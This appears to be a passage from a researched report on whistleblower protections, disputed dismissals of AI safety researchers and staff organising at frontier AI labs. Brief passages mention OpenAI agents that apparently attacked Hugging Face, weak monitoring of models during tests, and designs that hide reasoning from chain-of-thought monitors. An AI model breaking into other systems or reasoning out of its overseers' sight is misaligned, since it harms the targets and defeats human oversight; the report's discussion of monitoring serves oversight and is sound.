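| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts | OpenAI has a hotline; Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously | California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel |
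| Freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | OpenAI says that it encourages debate; former staff dispute this | None specific to AI |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No developer is known to have agreed | None specific to AI |

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was important, and pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline. It later published its policy on raising concerns. Google declined to comment. Anthropic, which the signatories had not singled out, wrote into the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement clauses must not stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

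The companies conceded most on the first two requests, which required them to give up the least. An internal channel lets a company hear a complaint first and decide what to do about it. No company agreed to the fourth request, which would have let employees decide when the company had failed and publish its secrets. Their refusal is understandable, because a researcher could sincerely misjudge the danger, and a competitor would learn the secret whether or not the researcher was right.

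### What the law protects

California's frontier AI safety law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. The law doesn't protect them if they go to a newspaper or an outside safety group instead.

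The protection is also limited to certain employees and to very large dangers. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in pretraining, like Coxon, might not qualify. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold for the danger as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had warned that OpenAI's agents might break into another company would have had trouble showing that she expected harm on that scale.

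A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses, signed in advance, to keep such disputes out of court. Unlike the government's programme for reporting securities fraud, it offers no reward, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

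The bill was still pending in November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley's bill may have been one of them.

Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But a vote to start debating the Senate's version failed in July, and the debate still had not begun by early November, as MeriTalk reported in *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On 1 December lawmakers were still circulating proposals for the final bill's contents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November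 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the final bill doesn't include the protections, senators will probably have to reintroduce Grassley's bill in the new Congress in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

A third route is through the House, where Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft AI law in June. The draft had its own whistleblower protections but would also override state laws on model development for three years, Semafor reported in *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. They later split it up, and the part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, this bill would move frontier safety laws such as California's to the federal level. Employees could therefore lose a weak state protection before they gained a federal one. Trahan has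 since been reworking the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than the bill.

Even under a good law, an employee would find retaliation hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and her co-authors point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that colleagues notice this.

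### Timnit Gebru and Google

The best-known dispute of this kind began at Google in December 2020. Timnit Gebru co-led the company's Ethical AI team and had helped write a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from internet text. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She replied with several conditions, such as being told who had reviewed the paper, and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave.

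Google says that she resigned. Jeff Dean, who then ran its AI division, told staff that she had submitted the paper only a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent research on reducing the problems it described. He said that she had threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions, and that the company had accepted her resignation.

Gebru says Google fired her. She had wanted to discuss her conditions after a holiday, but Google ended her employment at once. A manager told her this was partly because of an email in which she criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities.

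Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 people outside the company signed a letter calling on Google to explain its decision and commit to research integrity. Sundar Pichai apologised for how the episode had led some employees to question their place at Google, and promised a review. In February 2021 the company put a new executive in charge of responsible AI and changed how it handled sensitive departures, but it didn't reinstate Gebru.

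Almost as many employees signed the letter supporting Gebru as had signed the one against Project Maven, but they achieved much less. Google could let the Maven contract expire without saying that signing it had been a mistake, but reinstating Gebru would have meant overruling the managers who had removed her. She was also only one person, and Google could train its models without her team.

Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, publicly supported her and lost her own job that February. Google said that Mitchell had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Whether or not Google's account was accurate, colleagues could see that defending a dismissed researcher was risky.

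### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive information, and that asking outsiders for comments was normal at the company. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about its planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

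He believes the real reason was a memo he had written in 2023, which argued that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its technology. After a security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and OpenAI gave him a formal warning. He says the company told him when it dismissed him that the memo was a major reason he was being fired instead of warned again. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure.

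### The three dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang managed safety programmes and had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recalled Aschenbrenner's case in its coverage of the dismissals.

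All three had argued for keeping models easy to monitor. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and reading this "chain of thought" can show whether it is planning something it shouldn't. Newer designs could reason for longer while writing down less, which might make them more capable but harder to supervise. Over the summer, Balesni had helped write a proposal that companies agree not to build such designs. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

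On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique of this sort. OpenAI began to look for the source of the leak and suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of passing on the information. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, describes what followed. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had chatted with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with disappearing messages turned on. A week later OpenAI fired all three in separate, simultaneous meetings.

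OpenAI said that the dismissed safety team members had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in public. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune there was a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI said that the use of Signal, which was not an approved channel, was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that nobody lost a job for raising safety concerns. It has not published the details.

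The three answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source for The Information. They say they had no motive, because the article hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to the site.

They gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni said he had checked with his managers and removed secrets from his proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt, whom OpenAI had authorised him to talk to. Wang said OpenAI cited her opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself wasn't the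 problem, but didn't say what was.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal reasons, or because publishing it would reveal the secrets the company wants to protect. Companies have good reasons to guard the design of their models, and even Anthropic excludes model architectures from what its staff may share with METR. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation, which would make it hard for them to rebut OpenAI's reasons.

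Google's case against Mitchell and OpenAI's cases against Aschenbrenner and these three all involved the handling of information. Safety researchers see sensitive material and talk to outsiders as part of their work, so they have more chances than most engineers to break confidentiality rules, including innocently when the rules are vague. The similarity between the cases therefore doesn't by itself show that the companies were using the rules as an excuse.

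### OpenAI agrees with the people it fired

The letter ended by recommending that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. It also recommended that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that an OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. In a public statement on 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI promised to announce its outside assessors within weeks and accepted that the whole industry, including OpenAI, must commit to keeping models monitorable.

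Agreeing committed OpenAI to little that was new, since it had already promised to bring in evaluators and its chief scientist had already warned against a race towards unmonitorable designs. It signed up evaluators in November. Its terms with Apollo set clear rules for contact with employees, as the three had asked, but fall short of the open discussion they wanted. No industry-wide commitment on monitoring is known to have followed.

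In response to the dismissals, twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wanted to know by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising such concerns, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The three probably reached more people after losing their jobs than they had from inside the company.

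### Whether dismissals silence the people who stay

A dismissal can discourage colleagues even if it was justified. Suppose that a researcher would lose $5 million in unvested equity if OpenAI fired her, and that she thinks a blunt safety memo carries a 1% risk of that. Writing it has an expected cost of $50,000. If three colleagues lose their jobs and she now puts the risk at 10%, the cost rises to $500,000. A researcher who would give up $200,000 to raise her concern writes the memo in the first case but not in the second. (These figures are invented.)

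Her estimate of the risk depends on how well she understands the rules. If OpenAI showed that the three had done something she would never do, her estimate might return to 1%. Without an explanation, she has to guess which conversations might get her fired. The three researchers' main complaint is that OpenAI left staff to guess like this, and that complaint is valid whether or not the company had good grounds for firing them.

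Direct evidence that employees are afraid to speak out is limited. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. But he heard from people who chose to contact him, and he is a party to the dispute. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes former employees who also expect a chilling effect, and notes that current employees had not commented.

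Staff may stay silent because they are afraid, or because they trust the company's account, know too little to comment, or don't want to discuss colleagues' private affairs in public. After Google parted with Gebru, thousands of her colleagues signed a protest letter within days, so a disputed dismissal doesn't always silence people, at least not immediately. But signing a letter with thousands of others is much safer than writing a critical memo alone.

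The anonymous signatures on "A Right to Warn" and the July 2026 letter suggest that staff were already cautious long before October. A fair test would compare how many concerns employees raised before and after a dismissal. Large developers should have some of these numbers, since California requires them to run anonymous reporting channels, but none seems to have published the figures.

Researchers may keep quiet out of fear, but also because they conclude that speaking up is useless. The House Democrats' letter cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In late October OpenAI said that when it ran its new monitors on a replay of the attack,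 they raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. If the two employees had wanted similar monitoring, listening to them might have prevented the incident.

The new evaluators depend on employees like those two. Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because an audit report could look the same whether employees kept quiet out of fear or the company had little to hide.

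## Organised bargaining by AI staff

OpenAI was able to dismiss three safety researchers in October 2026 without delaying a model, but it could hardly have dismissed 300 of the people who train its models. Staff who organise, through a trade union or a less formal group, agree to act together, so each of them takes a smaller risk and the employer faces a larger loss. Staff at rival companies can also agree to make the same demand, which would weaken the usual excuse that a company can't be careful because its competitors won't be.

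### What a joint threat adds

Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety policy would cost a company $300 million and 40 of its researchers care enough to leave over it. If they leave one by one over several years, replacing them costs $5 million each, or $200 million in total, so the company keeps its old policy. If the same 40 researchers, with the same opinions, all leave in one week, the company must also postpone its next flagship model, which costs another $500 million. The total is then $700 million, so adopting the safety policy is cheaper.

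A strike threat works only if the company believes it, and each researcher wants to know that others will join before she commits. The staff letters of 2026 showed how many people were worried, but not how many would stop work. A staff organisation can ask its members privately whether they would strike, and announce a strike only when enough have agreed.

Many AI researchers could also live without a salary for months, which gives them an advantage over most strikers. But they could lose their unvested equity if a long strike ended in their dismissal.

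### Belfield's five factors in 2026

Belfield used five factors from labour economics to judge the bargaining power of AI workers in 2020. He thought four of them favoured the workers: the companies' products, their dependence on skill, the supply of labour, and the workers' commitment to acting together. He thought the fifth, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers.

He argued that tech companies can't withstand a long dispute because their products need constant maintenance, and that those selling to the public have to care about public opinion. The maintenance argument is weaker for frontier developers, because a finished model can keep serving customers while the researchers who trained it are on strike, provided the engineers who run it keep working. The strike delays the next model, and that delay may be very expensive, but the company doesn't lose its income on the first day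 as an airline does when its pilots walk out. Public opinion still matters, as the boycott of ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal showed, though probably less to a developer that sells mainly to businesses.

Conditions for organised bargaining have improved a little. In 2020 few tech workers belonged to unions, and confidentiality agreements kept many of them quiet even after they left. OpenAI and Anthropic have since dropped their worst exit terms. In Britain, unions gained a right of access to workplaces on 30 October 2026, and Google soon signed an agreement that lets the union Prospect hold meetings in its offices (ITPro, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement covers about 7,000 employees but excludes DeepMind (UA.News, *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*). American unions have made much less progress. Kate Andrias, a labour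 law professor at Columbia, puts union membership in professional and technical services at 1.3% (*The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*).

Belfield also thought that AI organisations couldn't keep running with a skeleton crew, because their skilled staff were hard to replace. The people who train frontier models are still hard to replace. He expected workers to lose some power if companies moved from research to applying existing methods, which takes less skill.

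The leading AI researchers probably have more bargaining power than in 2020, and ordinary engineers have less. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 when Belfield wrote, and he expected universities to produce many more. Demand for top researchers grew even faster, as Meta's offers in 2025 showed. But *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that tech companies laid off close to 400,000 people between the start of 2025 and June 2026. The difference in bargaining power is a problem for a union, which needs large numbers to win a ballot and scarce researchers to make a strike effective.

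Staff's commitment to acting together is the hardest thing to judge. In the largest action Belfield describes, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day in November 2018 over sexual harassment, not AI. The walkout helped to end a rule that had forced full-time staff to take such disputes to private arbitration. Protest has since become riskier. In 2024, Google fired 50 employees after they protested against a contract with Israel, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely (*AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*). Belfield hoped that the improvised campaigns he described would turn into lasting institutions, and staff have begun to build some.

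### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. She suggested that AI workers considering whether to leave should also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The Irish Times reported that the coalition began as an informal side project and aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments".

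In November Scott Alexander wrote that the group was already supporting interested employees and looking into other ways of organising. It doesn't seem to have published a membership figure or a list of demands, and no developer is publicly known to have negotiated with it. The group may have good reasons to work quietly, but a company is unlikely to fear a strike by an organisation whose size it doesn't know.

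### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff have come closest to a recognised union. In early May 2026, days after Google's deal with the Pentagon, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 employees. Only existing CWU members had voted on the bid, although news reports said that DeepMind workers had voted to unionise. Of these members, 98% supported it, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

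The campaigners want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook worth twice as much, partly because Mark Zuckerberg wouldn't accept an ethics board. Google accepted one and also promised that no military would use DeepMind's technology. According to Lovely, the board met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google gave them and their staff more pay and stock, and they stayed. The founders' scarce expertise helped them win the promise of a board, but they could not make Google keep it.

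If Google refuses the new demands, some staff are considering "research strikes". They would stop doing work that significantly improves Gemini, Google's main AI model, but continue making minor updates so that managers didn't notice. This would disrupt the part of the business that depends most on researchers, but managers won't change a policy in response to a strike they don't notice. British unions also normally have to hold a ballot and notify the employer before calling industrial action, which would rule out a secret union-led strike.

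Google did not recognise the unions voluntarily. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays the story from WIRED. The CWU's John Chadfield complained that management treated the earlier talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith. By 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number of voters at 1,200. No result had appeared by early December, and Google had not publicly met any of the demands.

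Even a clear victory might not force Google to discuss weapons. When a union wins recognition through the legal procedure, the employer must negotiate with it only on certain subjects, as Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) explains. By default these are pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to negotiate about more, and a right to refuse projects would fit under the allocation of work, a normal subject for collective agreements. But most collective agreements in Britain are binding "in honour only". If Google broke such an agreement, the union couldn't enforce it in court and would have to rely on industrial action.

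### Alexander's proposal

Alexander, who had argued against a wave of resignations, proposed in a November 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that AI staff organise instead. He doesn't think they need an official union. He suggests that a few colleagues could call themselves the "OpenAI Safety Union", or the "OpenAI Research Council" if they found "union" too hostile. He expects companies to negotiate even when the law doesn't require it, because a dozen top researchers who threaten to walk out are nearly irreplaceable.

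Such a group could demand that a company admit outside evaluators by a fixed date, or reveal how much computing power it gives to safety work. Alexander thinks the group would be useful even at a company whose leaders already care about safety. Executives struggle to make credible promises when nobody inside the company can hold them to their word. A staff group that would protest loudly if they broke a promise could make them easier to believe.

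His main example concerns looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so leave less written reasoning to monitor. Suppose OpenAI's leaders order their researchers to build one and the staff group refuses. Altman replies that Anthropic will build it first. The group then asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If they would, neither company has to worry that the other will build one first.

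The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" tried something similar with the Pentagon contracts, but its signatories only asked their leaders to stand together. A promise to strike would give OpenAI a much better reason to believe that Anthropic will hold back.

To make the deal, though, OpenAI's staff would have to tell people at a rival company what OpenAI plans to build. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers dismissed in October, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, KJZZ reports. He denies sharing company secrets, and OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. Telling Anthropic's staff about an unreleased design would be far riskier than talking to safety organisations. The two groups could avoid that risk by agreeing on a general rule in advance, such as not building models whose reasoning people can't read,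 but they would have to define "can't read" without comparing their employers' designs.

### What American labour law protects

Alexander relies on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, and he is right that staff don't need a recognised union to benefit from it. Section 7 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court applied it to seven workers without a union, ruling that their employer had illegally fired them for walking out of a freezing machine shop.

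The law is more restrictive about the goals workers may act together for. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the court protected a union newsletter that discussed the minimum wage and a state's labour laws, but it added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees. Alexander argues that many safety demands are also about working conditions, such as staffing levels on safety teams and protection for whistleblowers. His best example is AI that automates AI research, because it threatens the researchers' jobs. He concedes that staff probably couldn't argue that human extinction would worsen their working conditions, since it would be just as bad for everyone else.

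The looped transformer is a harder case because researchers who refused to build one would be objecting to the product, and a court might well decide that this has too little to do with their conditions of employment. American labour law also generally protects people who stop work altogether, but not those who keep working for pay while refusing some of their tasks. OpenAI could therefore probably discipline researchers legally if they refused only to work on the looped transformer. Alexander says staff can strike over such issues anyway and lose only their legal protection, which he thinks matters little when they are so hard to replace.

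He doesn't discuss supervisors, whom the Act excludes from its protection. Supervisors include people who use independent judgement to assign work to other employees or direct them. Many senior researchers lead teams, so the people whose threats would carry the most weight could be the easiest to fire. The courts also exclude managers who shape an employer's policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court counted the university's full-time professors as managers because they had so much say over academic matters. A company could argue the same about researchers who decide what it trains.

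Since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), employers have been able to hire permanent replacements during an ordinary strike, but the strikers generally remain employees with a claim to later vacancies. An employer can't permanently replace people who are striking against its own illegal conduct. Alexander is therefore roughly half right in writing that companies can replace strikers and then fire them because their jobs are filled.

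Enforcement may matter more than any of these rules. Employers can delay the recognition of a union for months or years, and the penalties for illegally firing organisers are "nearly nonexistent", according to Andrias. Alexander sees an advantage in slow courts, because he thinks human-level AI might arrive before they rule on a borderline strike. But an illegally fired researcher would wait just as long to get her job back.

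### Whether staff groups can make the deal that companies can't

OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together. Alexander thinks their employees could make the agreement for them, because deals between unions get less legal scrutiny than deals between companies. American law exempts much union activity from antitrust rules; without that exemption, an ordinary strike might count as an illegal conspiracy to restrict trade.

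Unions' exemption from antitrust law has limits. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court said that it protects a union that acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with "non-labor groups". In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), an electricians' union in New York had joined local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere. The union lost its exemption because businesses were part of the scheme.

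This creates a problem for Alexander's plan. He recommends organising even to employees who trust their company on safety, because they could make deals with a rival's staff that their executives can't. If the executives encouraged such a deal, a court could conclude that the companies had made it through their employees. If the executives stayed out of it, the staff would have a better claim to the exemption but would still have to show that model design is a labour issue.

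Alexander acknowledges some of this in a footnote. He writes that his example may "straddle the border of legality", and that the answer could depend on whether it looked like a tacit agreement between Altman and Amodei. He expects any penalty to be weak. That seems optimistic, since a business that wins an antitrust case can collect three times its losses, and the losses from a delayed frontier model could be very large. No court seems to have ruled on an agreement of this kind. Andrias adds that American employers have to bargain only with their own employees. OpenAI would have no duty to bargain with Anthropic's staff or over a standard for the whole industry.

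### Divided staff

Many tech workers are willing to organise, but mostly over their jobs or privacy. More than 4,500 Google employees signed an Alphabet Workers Union petition for better protection against layoffs, according to Večernji list's *Tisuće Googleovih radnika traže zaštitu od otkaza zbog procvata umjetne inteligencije*, a Croatian report based on The Guardian's. Only 191 Google employees had signed the July letter about the pace of AI by the evening it appeared. At Meta, over 1,600 people signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI, Bansal reports, while 62 signed the July letter. Each petition got about 25 times as many signatures as the letter did at the same company, though most staff at these companies don't work on frontier models and may never have seen the letter.

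Alexander suggests beginning with the issue of automation of researchers' jobs, which might attract colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe. But people who join to protect their jobs may not strike to demand outside evaluators, and those with valuable shares may oppose anything that delays a release.

An article published by Brookings is more hopeful, arguing that a small number of committed employees can influence how a company develops new technology because building it takes many people. This is plausible if the company needs those particular employees. In the earlier example, 40 researchers could have forced a $300 million concession from a company with thousands of staff, but only because the next model depended on them.

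### Developers without a staff group

A deal between OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff would not bind anyone else. Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer. Suppose, using invented percentages, that OpenAI has four serious rivals and that a staff group at each would make the company 90% likely to hold back. If the four decide independently, there is about a 66% chance that they all hold back. If two of them have no staff group and are each only 30% likely to hold back, that chance falls to about 7%. Nobody at xAI appears to have signed even the July letter, so a staff group there seems unlikely to form soon.

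Alexander replies that a deal between two companies could still give the industry a standard and governments a starting point. Lovely similarly argues that if Google's staff forced it to withdraw from military contracts, OpenAI and SpaceX might take the work, but their employees also have bargaining power and could do the same.

### If AI can do the researchers' work

Frontier developers are trying to build AI that can do AI research. If they succeed, they will no longer need the researchers whose scarcity gives staff bargaining power. Lovely expects this to take longer than some people in the industry do, but thinks companies will eventually be able to replace their most expensive workers with computer chips.

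Researchers could lose their bargaining power well before that. In the example of the 40 researchers, their departure cost the company $700 million and the policy cost $300 million. If AI could do a share a of their work, and the damage fell in proportion, the threat would succeed only while

(1 − a) × $700 million > $300 million

Once a reaches about 57%, the company would no longer gain by giving way to its researchers, even though it would still need them for more than 40% of their work.

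Alexander and Lovely both conclude that staff should act soon. Alexander thinks that AI could start making researchers obsolete as early as 2027, and that they may never have this much leverage again. The two disagree about what staff can win. Alexander thinks research automation is a promising first issue to bargain over, because it threatens everyone's job. Lovely thinks AI workers can influence whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but doesn't expect them to prevent the automation of research, since that is what the companies want most. If Lovely is right, staff are least likely to win the concession that would preserve their bargaining power.

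Official channels are also slow. The DeepMind campaign took six months to go from its first letter to applying for a ballot. An informal group could move faster, but it would have less legal protection and no right to make the company negotiate.

Any concessions that staff win early would also have to last after staff lose their leverage. A promise that only a strike can enforce becomes worthless once a strike would no longer hurt the company. DeepMind's first ethics board lapsed even while its researchers were still very hard to replace. Staff who expect to lose their bargaining power would do better to ask for measures that others can enforce, such as a contract that lets outside evaluators publish their findings, or their employer's support for a law.
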